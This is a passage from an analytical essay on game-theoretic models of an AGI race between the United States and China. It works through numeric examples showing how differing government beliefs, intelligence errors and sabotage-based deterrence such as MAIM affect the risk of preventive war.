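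The United States might accelerate before China changes its mind. In the coordination game, a government stays at the baseline only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. The confidence it needs is the gain from accelerating divided by R, which is 2/3 with these numbers. If American leaders saw a 40% chance that China had privately become convinced, they would be only 60% confident in Chinese restraint and would accelerate. The race would happen even if they were wrong about China.

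Abraham and colleagues recognise this problem. They say a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will, and they recommend ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. But in their model, neither country can be mistaken about the other's payoffs.

### How soon AGI seems to be

In a second version of their model, the two countries choose a pace in every round, and AGI may arrive in any round, ending the game. Until then, each country collects returns from ordinary progress in AI. Repetition can support cooperation even where the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma. Under one arrangement, both countries stay at the baseline pace until either accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

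If R = 1 and we ignore the returns from ordinary progress, staying at the baseline is worth 6 under the first set of numbers. A country that breaks the arrangement gets 7 if AGI arrives in that round, before the other side can respond, and 5 if it doesn't. At a 20% chance of arrival, breaking the arrangement is worth 5.4, so the country cooperates. At 70% it is worth 6.4, so the country defects. The two choices are worth the same at 50%.

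The chance of arrival is where expectations about timing enter, and in the model it is one fixed number that both countries know. Real governments would each have their own. If one thought that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving before the next opportunity to respond and the other thought 70%, the second would break the arrangement while the first was still content with it. Neither the technology nor the prize would have to change. (How long a "round" lasts depends on how quickly each side can detect that the other has accelerated, so the same expected date for AGI could produce a low chance or a high one.)

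### A race that catastrophe does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that states in the last stage of an AGI race won't slow down, however great the danger. His model also has two states, but their choice is whether to deploy AGI now or wait. He uses "preemption" in the economic sense of moving before a competitor does, and neither state attacks the other.

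The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With some probability s, its AGI is safe and it collects the value V. With probability 1 − s, a catastrophe costs each state K. The other state, the follower, pays nothing to deploy and, in the extreme case where the winner takes everything, gets nothing if the AGI is safe. If the AGI is unsafe it suffers K just the same. The payoffs in that case are

- deploying first: s × V − (1 − s) × K − I
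- letting the rival deploy: − (1 − s) × K.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state therefore deploys when s × V is greater than I, regardless of the size of K.

With I = 1, s = 0.5 and K = 10, states race to deploy once AGI is worth more than 2, but deployment has a positive expected value, counting the risk of catastrophe, only when AGI is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". There, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Doubling K to 20 raises the upper limit to 22 but leaves the lower one at 2, so a greater danger widens the region without making states less willing to race.

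The share of AGI's value that the follower keeps is the closest this model comes to including a belief about stakes. Tan sets it at about zero, on the grounds that the first state to get AGI will dominate the second in every field. If leaders thought the follower would keep a quarter, the value at which they start racing would double from 2 to 4. If they expected an equal split, they would not race at any value. The result therefore depends on a claim about AGI that both governments accept in the model but that Fearon, for one, rejects.

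#### A doubtful government in this race

In the next case, one government's estimate of AGI's value falls from 4 to 1.5, while the other's stays at 4. A world where nobody deploys AGI counts as 0 in the last column.

| | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** both governments | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| **After:** the doubtful government | −5.25 | −5 | 0 |
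| **After:** the other government | −4 | −5 | 0 |

Before the change, both governments race to deploy. Afterwards, the doubtful government prefers to wait even if it is sure that its rival will deploy. If the convinced government doesn't know this, it deploys to beat a rival that has already dropped out. If it does know, it no longer has to choose between −4 and −5, because it can wait too and get 0. Tan likewise argues that if reliable monitoring shows a rival to be technically incapable of deploying, a state has nobody to beat and goes back to asking whether deployment is worthwhile in itself.

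This is quite different from what one doubtful government achieved in Abraham and colleagues' model, because the two models make different assumptions about what a country loses by accelerating. In their model, a country that accelerates suffers only the harm that both countries share, so a small prize is enough to keep it racing. In this one, the state that deploys also bears a loss of its own. If accelerating in the earlier model gave each country a separate loss of 0.8, the doubtful China would drop out there too, although the United States would carry on alone.

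The cancellation depends on the belief that the rival will deploy, which Tan takes for granted in comparing "deploy" with "let the rival deploy". He says explicitly that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is the default. If a leader instead gives the rival some chance r of deploying while the leader waits, waiting is worth −5 × r, ignoring whatever the state might gain by deploying later. With AGI worth 4 to both states, deploying is better only if r is above 80%. If K doubles to 20, r has to be above 90%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless leaders are certain that the rival will deploy.

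Tan expects a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that shows what could happen, to have little effect on the race, because it would only make leaders raise their estimates of K. This follows if nothing else changes. But a disaster that frightened both governments might also lead each to think the other had become less likely to deploy, which could bring r below the level at which they race.

#### When each government thinks it is the safer one

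Unlike the basic model, one extension lets the two sides disagree. A government may believe that its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, which gives it another reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the saviour premium and calculates it as the cost of catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. With K = 10, a government that gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 45% will deploy once AGI is worth more than 1, half the earlier threshold. If it gives its rival's AGI only a 40% chance, it will deploy an AGI that is worth almost nothing.

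Both governments can believe that they are the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. In the extension, these two beliefs are enough to produce the effect, whatever safety work either side does. Because the premium grows with K, the leader who most fears a catastrophe and least trusts the rival has the strongest reason to hurry, which reverses the usual relation between fear and caution. Tan mentions that the difference in care could also be real, if the two sides invest different amounts in safety.

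### Adding the option to attack

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds force to the game, with the United States and China as the players. It starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This requires that sabotaging a cooperative rival gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it, and that cooperating while the rival sabotages gives the lowest payoff.

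He then adds "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough in AGI might produce), repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition more intense and the situation less stable. The last version adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) and proliferation. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on preventing the technology's spread.

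Repetition makes matters worse in Root's model but can improve them in Abraham and colleagues' model. These results need not conflict, because repetition helps in the latter only if AGI is unlikely to arrive before the other side can respond. A weapon that might appear suddenly and settle the contest would undermine the patience this requires.

A leader could order a strike to prevent a wonder weapon simply because they expect one. Beliefs about shared risks matter too. If only one government takes misalignment seriously, it has a reason to cooperate, but its rival still has a reason to sabotage. To estimate war risk with a model of this type, an analyst would therefore need to know the probability that each government assigns to each of Root's additions.

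### Rational, informed and afraid

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are unusually explicit about what they assume leaders know. They say the case for an American project to build superintelligence before China does needs two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and aware of this. They accept both for the sake of argument and ask what else follows.

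One thing that follows is a danger of war. A rival that is rational and aware will see the American project as a threat to its existence, and may judge that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories is less risky than letting the project finish. (They call such an attack preemptive, but in Levy's terms it is preventive.) Katzke and Futerman see just three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of this:

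- its nuclear-armed rivals have not woken up to what superintelligence implies
- it can mislead them about how far its project has got
- China thinks its own chance of winning is good enough that an attack isn't worth the risk.

All three concern what the rival believes. Katzke and Futerman reject the first because an unaware rival would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race. They think the second is unlikely because energy use, supply chains and researchers' activities would reveal a project of that size. The third would require a contest so close that it left no time for safety.

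The argument against the first condition is that the United States has no reason to race if China is unaware, but this holds only if American leaders know that China is unaware. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is racing has the same motive to race as one that is right. If it starts a large project for that reason, the project may alert the rival.

They then describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, with the same structure as the coordination game above. In their illustration, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed matrix matches the text only if the column player's payoff comes first in the two cells where only one state races.) Each state wants to hold back if the other does. With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff as long as a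 state thinks its rival is more than 1/9 (about 11%) likely to hold back.

That figure is much more encouraging than the 2/3 in the earlier example because the model gives racing alone a low value. Katzke and Futerman set this value low because the racer might provoke a war, lose control of its superintelligence, or see its political system captured by the few people who control the machine. The payoff applies only to a leader who shares these fears. A leader who is confident of controlling superintelligence and values winning alone at 12 faces a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance about the rival will make restraint the better choice.

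They also give an example in which the decision depends on a probability. American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will. They consider a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, so they build it. If they had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, holding back would have been the better choice.

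### Deterrence that needs a shared belief

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as an argument, without a formal game-theoretic model. It argues that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". A rival's project may be threatening because the rival could use a powerful AI it controls or could lose control of it. Since each state expects the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, neither makes one.

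Sabotage may begin with hacking and, in extreme cases, extend to destroying data centres. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. The ability to sabotage also affects how dangerous a failure of deterrence would be. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, a situation *Against racing to AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

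These conditions leave out the beliefs that the threat depends on. Oscar Delaney brings them in with an essay for IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that restates the argument as three claims, taking the United States as the leader for simplicity:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will attack the American programme to prevent this.
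3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The first claim is explicitly about belief. The second depends on what China expects an attack to achieve and how it expects the United States to respond. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, so the second claim depends partly on China's forecast of the third. The third depends on whether American leaders believe China's threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that Washington might mistake the next one for a bluff.

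It helps to separate what China would really do from what American leaders expect it to do.

| | US expects an attack | US expects no attack |
|---|---|---|
| **China would attack** | The US holds back and China has no need to attack | The US races and China attacks |
| **China would not attack** | The US holds back because of a threat that isn't there | The US races and nobody stops it |

MAIM describes the upper left cell, where both governments believe that superintelligence would ruin China and both know that China would fight to prevent it. The attack happens in the upper right cell, where China is just as determined but American leaders don't realise it. Any model that gives both governments the same correct beliefs leaves out that cell, and with it the most obvious way for this kind of deterrence to end in war. (Whether governments have the foresight that MAIM requires is disputed.)

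American leaders could also expect an attack and race anyway, if they thought their programme would survive it. Delaney mentions underground data centres and training spread over many sites as ways to protect it. China might think that its attacks would stop the programme while the United States thought they would fail, which would give China a reason to attack and the United States a reason to keep racing. Russia and Japan were in a similar position before their war in 1904.

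The two sides may not be able to correct such errors in time. There is no obvious line at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and the United States could increase its computing power in steps too small to provoke a response. Delaney gives two replies. The first is that an ambiguous threat can still deter, as Russia's caution about flying into NATO airspace suggests. The second is that China would probably begin with hacking and minor sabotage, and Washington would learn from these first attacks how serious China was. The second reply is reassuring only if the United States interprets the early attacks correctly and doesn't escalate.

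Delaney puts his credence in the three claims at about 70%, 60% and 60%, with the last two conditional on those before them. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, which isn't an estimate of war risk. The same figures give about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) for the more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Even that isn't the chance of war, because the United States could continue its programme behind better defences.

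The 17% also excludes some attacks. Delaney's second claim holds only if attacks delay American AI by six months or more. An attack that failed, or caused a delay of only two months, would not count, though it could still start a war. The definition also fits deterrence poorly, because a threat that works perfectly leads to no attack. An estimate of war risk would need separate probabilities for an attempted attack, the damage it causes and the response to it.

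### What shared, correct information leaves out

If both governments know the true payoffs, war cannot result from one leader overestimating AGI or the other dismissing a real threat as a bluff. A race may still be wasteful, and Powell's commitment problem can still cause a war. Solving for an equilibrium takes the assumption further, because each government's choice is then the best reply to what the other actually does. The models are therefore of little use for studying intelligence failures, false reassurance or governments that change their minds at different times. In these models, a government also has no reason to boast about its programme or hide it, since the other side already knows the truth.

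Abraham and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list private information and differing interpretations of the same evidence by two countries as limitations, and say that either could change the strategies. They defend the simple version on the grounds that a few neutral parameters give policymakers a common starting point and help to separate dangers that come from the technology from those that better coordination could remove. Katzke and Futerman have a different defence. They accept their opponents' assumption that states are well informed for the sake of argument.

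Modellers have a strong practical reason to keep their models simple. Abraham and colleagues' one-round game has four numbers, A, B, x and R. If each government has its own estimate of all four, there are eight. If each also estimates what the other thinks, there are sixteen, and every further layer (what Washington thinks Beijing thinks Washington thinks) adds eight more. Nobody can observe any of these directly. With so many free numbers, a modeller could produce almost any result, and a reader would have trouble telling which assumption produced it.

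A simple model also serves as a benchmark. The examples with a doubtful government make sense only when compared with the version where both governments agree, because the comparison shows what the difference in belief changed.

The benchmark is a poor substitute for an estimate, however, because its errors don't all go in the same direction. Assigning two governments that disagree the average of their beliefs can make a race look either less or more likely than it is. In the coordination game with R = 3, two governments that value being first at 10 and 16 both accelerate, but if both valued it at the average of 13, they could safely stay at the baseline. In Tan's race, the average of 4 and 1.5 is 2.75, which is above the point at which states start racing. Two governments with that average belief would both rush to deploy, while the real ones would both wait if the convinced government knew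 of its rival's doubts.

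## How do models represent errors about a rival's progress?

Political scientists who study nuclear proliferation have long modelled governments that don't know what a rival is building. In these models, one state (the watcher, below) follows another's weapons programme through imperfect intelligence. The watcher may attack a programme that doesn't exist, attack too early, or find out too late. AI programmes differ from nuclear weapons programmes in important ways, but much of the reasoning still applies.

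### A programme that may not exist

In the models by Fearon and Powell, power shifts without any government choosing it, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If the adversary can see that choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. If the investment might go undetected, the government is tempted to finish a weapon in secret. Its adversary knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

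A simple game with hypothetical payoffs shows why neither side can safely make the same choice every time. Starting a secret programme lowers the builder's payoff by 0.05, and success raises it by 0.5. An attack lowers each side's payoff by 0.2, while a successful programme lowers the watcher's by 0.5. The watcher therefore prefers to attack if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that a programme exists. If there is one, the watcher has a 50% chance of detecting it.

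The builder would always start a programme if the watcher attacked only on proof, so the watcher could not safely treat a lack of proof as a sign that there was no programme. But if the watcher always attacked, the builder would save the expense of a programme, and the attacks would be pointless. In equilibrium, the builder starts a programme 57% of the time, and the watcher attacks two-thirds of the time when it finds no proof. Of those attacks, 60% hit a state with no programme. If the watcher could always detect a programme, the builder would not start one and the watcher would not attack.

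A larger share of attacks are mistaken when the watcher loses less by attacking. If its loss falls to 0.1, a 20% suspicion is enough for it to attack, and 80% of the attacks it makes without proof hit nothing. A government that expects to lose almost nothing by deniable sabotage would therefore make a larger share of its attacks in error.

For AGI, the game fits a secret government project better than the race as a whole. The American and Chinese governments each know that the other country's companies are working on advanced AI, but not how far they have got.

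### A programme that may be nearly finished

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, treat the programme's existence as known and its success as a matter of chance. Two states bargain over a stream of benefits, round after round. One already has a new weapon, and in each round the other has a probability λ of getting it. The holder would win a war today with probability p, but only with the lower probability p′ once both have the weapon. A war costs the two sides c1 and c2 in every round from then on. With d again for the weight of the future, the holder attacks when

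p − c1 + [d / (1 − d)] × λ × (p − p′) > 1 + [d / (1 − d)] × λ × (c1 + c2).

The commitment problem is the same as Fearon's, but war now requires a shift in power that both exceeds the combined costs of fighting and is likely to come soon. With the monopolist's numbers from earlier (p = 0.9, p′ = 0.5, d = 0.9) and costs of 0.1 a round for each side, the holder attacks once it believes the rival has more than about an 11% chance of success in the coming round.

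λ usually rises as a programme advances, so the watching state has reason to put off war until success looks close. The delay gives its rival a chance to succeed earlier than expected. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union before being surprised by its first atomic test in 1949.

It also gives the developing state a reason to hide its progress. Suppose a round lasts a year and the rival is equally likely to succeed in any of the next 20 years. A holder who could follow every step would wait until the year of success and attack then, so war would be certain. A holder who sees nothing would start by putting the chance of the rival succeeding in the coming year at 5%. That chance rises and first exceeds 11% in the thirteenth year, by which time there is a 60% chance that the rival has succeeded. Secrecy therefore cuts the chance of war from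 100% to 40%.

Perfect visibility brings peace in Debs and Monteiro's model but war in this example, because their builder can decide not to start, while Bas and Coe's developer never stops. An AI programme lies between the two. A government can cancel its own project, but shutting down a whole commercial industry is much harder. A rival that expects the work to continue whatever it does gains less by threatening to attack.

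### What one warning is worth

In both models, a leader uses Bayes' rule to turn intelligence into a probability that a danger is real. The rule combines what the leader believed beforehand (the prior) with how often the warning would appear if the danger were real and how often it would appear if it were not.

Suppose a leader gives a 10% chance to the rival being within a year of AGI. An intelligence service then reports that the rival is close. The service catches 80% of real breakthroughs, so it misses 20%, and it raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where the rival is not close. Out of 1,000 such situations, the rival is close in 100, and the service gives 80 correct warnings. In the other 900 it gives 90 false ones. The leader's new belief (the posterior) should be

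80 / (80 + 90) = 47%.

More than half the intelligence service's warnings are false, even though the service is right far more often than it is wrong. A leader's confidence in a warning depends mostly on their prior beliefs, so leaders who start from different beliefs draw different conclusions from the same warning.

| Belief before | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|
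| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 22% | 69% | 6% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

At a prior of 2%, six warnings in seven are false, but a sensible leader will ignore them, so most of these false alarms do no harm. In the two-period case, the attack threshold was about 69%. If a leader is certain that AGI would be decisive, a single warning is enough to reach that threshold once the prior is about 22%. Nearly a third of warnings are false at that prior, and each is enough to justify an attack.

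Leaders can also decide to attack because they misjudge how reliable a warning is. A leader who hears that the intelligence service catches 80% of breakthroughs may conclude that a warning is 80% likely to be true, and attack even when their prior probability of a breakthrough was 10%. A leader who overrates the service may do the same. If they think its false-alarm rate is 2% when it is really 10%, their posterior is 82%. A war-risk model that includes beliefs about progress therefore needs the leader's estimate of the service's accuracy as well as its actual accuracy.

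A second warning would raise the belief from 47% to 88%, but only if it were independent of the first. If both agencies based their warnings on the same leaked test score, the second would add no evidence, and the belief should stay at 47%.

### Why no news can be bad news

Bas and Coe built this kind of updating into a later model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). The developing state's programme has two stages. In each period, a programme in the first stage moves to the second with probability ε, and one in the second stage produces a weapon with probability λ. The watcher has probability σ of learning the programme's current stage in each period, and otherwise receives no information. It would attack at once if it knew the programme was in the second stage.

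The watcher's belief rises while it hears nothing, because the programme has had more time to advance. After i silent periods since it was last sure that the programme was in the first stage, the probability of the second stage is

S / [(1 − ε)^i + S],

where S adds up, for every possible timing, the chance that the programme has moved on and has not yet produced a weapon. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.25, the belief is 16% after one silent period, 27% after two, 35% after three and 41% after four. Bas and Coe prove that the watcher's best policy is a threshold, attacking after a certain number of silent periods. If the threshold falls at 40%, this watcher attacks after the fourth, and there is a 59% chance that the programme is still in its first stage. They call such a case a mistaken war, although the watcher has made no error of reasoning.

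Bas and Coe also tested the theory on past nuclear programmes, and report that the state of a programme and intelligence estimates of it explain most encounters between a developer and a potential attacker. The evidence on beliefs is weaker than this result suggests, because the United States was the only potential attacker whose intelligence estimates they had, and they often used American estimates in place of other countries'. They counted a programme as near success if, according to the estimate, it could produce a weapon within four years.

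### When more information makes things worse

In this model, better intelligence reduces mistaken wars but does not necessarily reduce wars overall. Each reassuring report resets the watcher's belief to zero and gives the programme more time, while each alarming one triggers an attack. Which effect is stronger depends on how patient the watcher was initially. The table applies Bas and Coe's formulas with the values of ε and λ used above, holding the watcher's patience fixed.

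| | Stage visible 20% of the time | Stage visible 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks after one silent period** | War 94%, weapon 6% | War 86%, weapon 14% |
| **Attacks only on proof** | War 38%, weapon 62% | War 71%, weapon 29% |

For the nervous watcher, better monitoring prevents some wars and lets more programmes succeed. For the patient watcher, who makes no mistaken attacks at either level of monitoring, better monitoring nearly doubles the chance of war because it reveals more programmes in time for an attack.

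A similar problem arises in research on technology races, even when no one attacks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the safety level it chose. The risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

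The size of the effect depends on how much each team hates losing. These chances of disaster, calculated from the model's rules, are for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | If losing is as bad as disaster | If losing is half as good as winning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
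| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The harm comes from a team learning its own capability, because a team that discovers it is weak cuts safety to stay in the race, while one that discovers it is strong doesn't add any. Learning the rival's capability as well leaves the average risk unchanged in the hostile case and lowers it in the milder one. Risk still varies widely between races. In the hostile case with both capabilities known, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.05 gives 95%.

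Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study this trade-off in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Rivals have more incentive to cut corners if they learn that they are close, and less if they learn that they are far apart. Whether accurate information about each other's AI would make the United States and China safer therefore depends partly on how close they are, which nobody proposing to share information can know in advance.

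### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

Outsiders have few things to count when they try to measure a rival's progress in AI. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps contrasts AI with nuclear forces, whose missiles and deployments outsiders can observe. The evidence of progress in AI is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Developers can copy code, conceal it or disclose only parts of it. Companies do much of the leading work, and their timetables may differ from their governments', so a government that wanted to signal restraint might not be able to speak for its own laboratories. A company can also keep its strongest model for internal use and publish scores only for an older one.

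Hardware is easier to find. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to obtain their information. Kreps also counts published evaluations and energy use as useful signs of a rival's progress. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judge that visibility is probably high while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

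Most of the evidence available to a state watching a rival shows what the rival is spending rather than what it has achieved. In Bas and Coe's two-stage model, evidence that the rival is investing has no effect on the watcher's estimate of the rival's stage, because the watcher already assumes that the rival invests whenever it can. A new data centre is a little more informative, since computing power limits which models a company can train. But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the experiments inside are going well. The breakthrough that matters most for estimating progress may be an improvement in method, which a watcher is more likely to learn about from a spy or a defector than from a photograph.

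A developer's statements about its own progress may not help a rival judge that progress. Bas and Coe note that a state trying to avoid attack should claim slow progress whether or not it's true, so a rival should ignore any claim it can't check. When claims can be checked, a state far from success has reason to allow inspections, while one close to success has reason to refuse them. AI companies complicate this because they may want investors and customers to think they are ahead, and saying so could both raise a company's share price and alarm a foreign government.

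### Can deterrence work if nobody can see?

One of the main objections to MAIM, the scheme of deterrence by threatened sabotage, is that states have poor visibility into a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja report two versions of this objection from their critics. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues fear that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks, and Jason Ross Arnold says that a sudden jump in capability could catch a state off guard. In terms of the warning example, the first error is a false alarm and the second is a miss.

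Hendrycks and Khoja agree that uncertainty about a rival's progress raises the odds of conflict, but they argue that this uncertainty comes with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Even without MAIM, rational states that cannot see their rival's progress and have no cooperative arrangements would be driven to escalate early or by miscalculation. MAIM, they argue, at least gives states a reason to make progress more visible, through AI-assisted inspections of data centres and ways to verify where chips are. Few governments would accept such intrusions without the threat of sabotage.

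This is a good reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a world where no state would think of attacking, but it is less convincing as a claim that MAIM improves on an unregulated race. Under MAIM, governments would prepare sabotage and treat it as legitimate before verification exists. In the hidden-programme game above, making attacks easier led the watcher to attack on less suspicion, and a larger share of its blind attacks hit nothing. Whether MAIM reduces error would depend on whether inspections or malware were ready first.

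Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that AI is hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often identical in function. Checking what a rival does with AI would mean looking into its military and economic secrets, which is more access than most arms-control inspectors have asked for. Barnett and Scher identify a related difficulty for any regime based on threats of sabotage, because security at AI projects has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere.

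David Abecassis, another critic, argues that AI systems working on better AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks of starting, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Even a slow transition gives the rival time to respond only if it notices that the transition has begun. If its intelligence service has a 20% chance each month of detecting the transition, the service will miss it for three months about half the time, and for a whole year about 7% of the time.

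### Is ambiguity the main danger?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. If states can't tell whether a new capability is defensive, they assume the worst. She compares the approach to AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a quick and fairly open race to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one.

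Kreps expects AGI itself to help by forecasting how a crisis would unfold. Governments could simulate the likely effects of a blockade or sanctions before ordering them, and rivals who used similar simulations would at least have compatible expectations.

Kreps considers several objections. Development might produce a patchwork of secret "almost-AGIs" that fail in unpredictable ways. This is the ambiguity she fears, so it supports her diagnosis, but it also shows how badly a hurried race could go if it weren't open. Governments might treat a shared system's output as neutral truth and build its mistakes into their decisions. Or a system might state something false, and the error might grow through a chain of decisions until it caused an escalation. Kreps replies that such errors are becoming rarer, and that armed forces should start testing the systems early and agree on how to respond when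 they misfire. That is sensible, but testing takes time, and a fast race leaves less of it. Fewer errors also don't necessarily mean less danger, because people who rarely catch a system in a mistake may stop checking.

The objection about secrecy is the most serious. Kreps concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may fall behind. She also concedes that China might see an advantage in concealment. Her argument still assumes moderate transparency, enough for governments to follow test results, training scale and other signs of capability. She hopes that rival states will open up in small, verifiable steps because both want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation. Bas and Coe's reasoning suggests that this approach will fail when it is needed most, because a state close to success has the strongest motive to hide its progress.

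Without the transparency, speed can make matters worse. If ε doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 in the two-stage example, the watcher's belief passes 40% after two silent periods instead of four. Bas and Coe find that a large increase in the ease of the first stage generally raises the probability of both war and mistaken war, because the watcher loses patience sooner. (A small increase can have the opposite effect, since the programme may finish before the watcher acts.)

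Kreps is right that a faster race has some benefit because it shortens the period of ambiguity. If the risk of war is 1% a year, 20 ambiguous years carry a total risk of about 18%, and five carry about 5%. But the benefit disappears if racing faster raises the annual risk to about 4%.

Uncertainty about whether a rival has a secret programme makes war more likely in Debs and Monteiro's model, but uncertainty about what a new technology will do makes it less likely in Bas and Coe's 2012 model. Most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly, so a state that doesn't know what the next one will do should expect a change too small to fight over. War before either side has the technology is more likely when both can estimate its effects confidently and expect them to be large and one-sided. *Peaceful Uncertainty* likewise finds that models in which states foresee shifts in power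 predict too much war. When states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, commitment problems can still cause war, but less often.

These results are about leaders who expect something ordinary when they lack information. Jervis's leaders assume the worst, so an unknown AGI frightens them more than a known one. Kreps's claim therefore depends on leaders' psychology as much as on the technology. It also depends on what governments would learn if the ambiguity were cleared up, since this would calm both sides only if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence.

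The case for hurrying also depends on when AGI will arrive. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which is long enough for ambiguity to cause a great deal of damage. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. On his timetable, the ambiguous period would be short even if nobody tried to shorten it. He also considers the speed of the race dangerous in itself because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety.

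## What changes when Washington and Beijing believe different things?

If Washington and Beijing disagree about AGI's importance, the disagreement can keep the peace, because a government that doubts AGI's importance has little reason to attack over it. The disagreement can also lead to an attack that the victim never thought possible. The table sorts the cases by what each leadership believes about the stakes. A leadership "thinks AGI decisive" here if it believes the first state to have AGI would very likely gain a decisive advantage.

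| | Who might attack, and why | What the other side would fail to expect |
|---|---|---|
| **Both think AGI decisive** | The side behind, to avoid becoming helpless, or the side ahead, to keep its lead | The timing, though hardly the motive |
| **Only the side ahead does** | The side ahead, if the other begins to catch up | That anyone would fight over an ordinary industry |
| **Only the side behind does** | The side behind, before the other finishes | That its laboratories look like a threat to the rival's survival |
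| **Neither does** | Nobody, over AGI | A sudden change of mind in the other capital |

If Washington and Beijing are both convinced of AGI's importance, each can guess the other's fears from its own. They then have the strongest motives to attack, but also good reasons to guard their laboratories and talk to each other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race would feel as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when desperation drove them into a disastrous war.

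Mueller considers the United States ahead in frontier AI, so in the second row Washington is convinced about AGI while Beijing is doubtful. China might be building AI mainly for its factories while American leaders believed it was about to end their lead. Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. That finding would apply here, and Beijing would have little idea that it was in danger.

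In the third row, Beijing is convinced but Washington is not. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential, to avoid alarming a rival in Beijing's position. He also admits that the American government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that attract investment by overselling it.

If neither government thinks AGI would be decisive, their AI industries could still be attacked in a war over something else, such as Taiwan. Tension over AGI itself stays low only while both remain doubtful, and one striking demonstration could convince one government but not the other.

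### Can rational governments disagree?

Game theorists usually assume a common prior, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities. Any later disagreement must then come from private information, which only one side has. If their priors differ, two governments could share all their information and still disagree.

A popular explanation of war is mutual optimism, in which both sides fight because each expects to gain more from war than from a settlement. Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that private information cannot produce such a war between rational governments.

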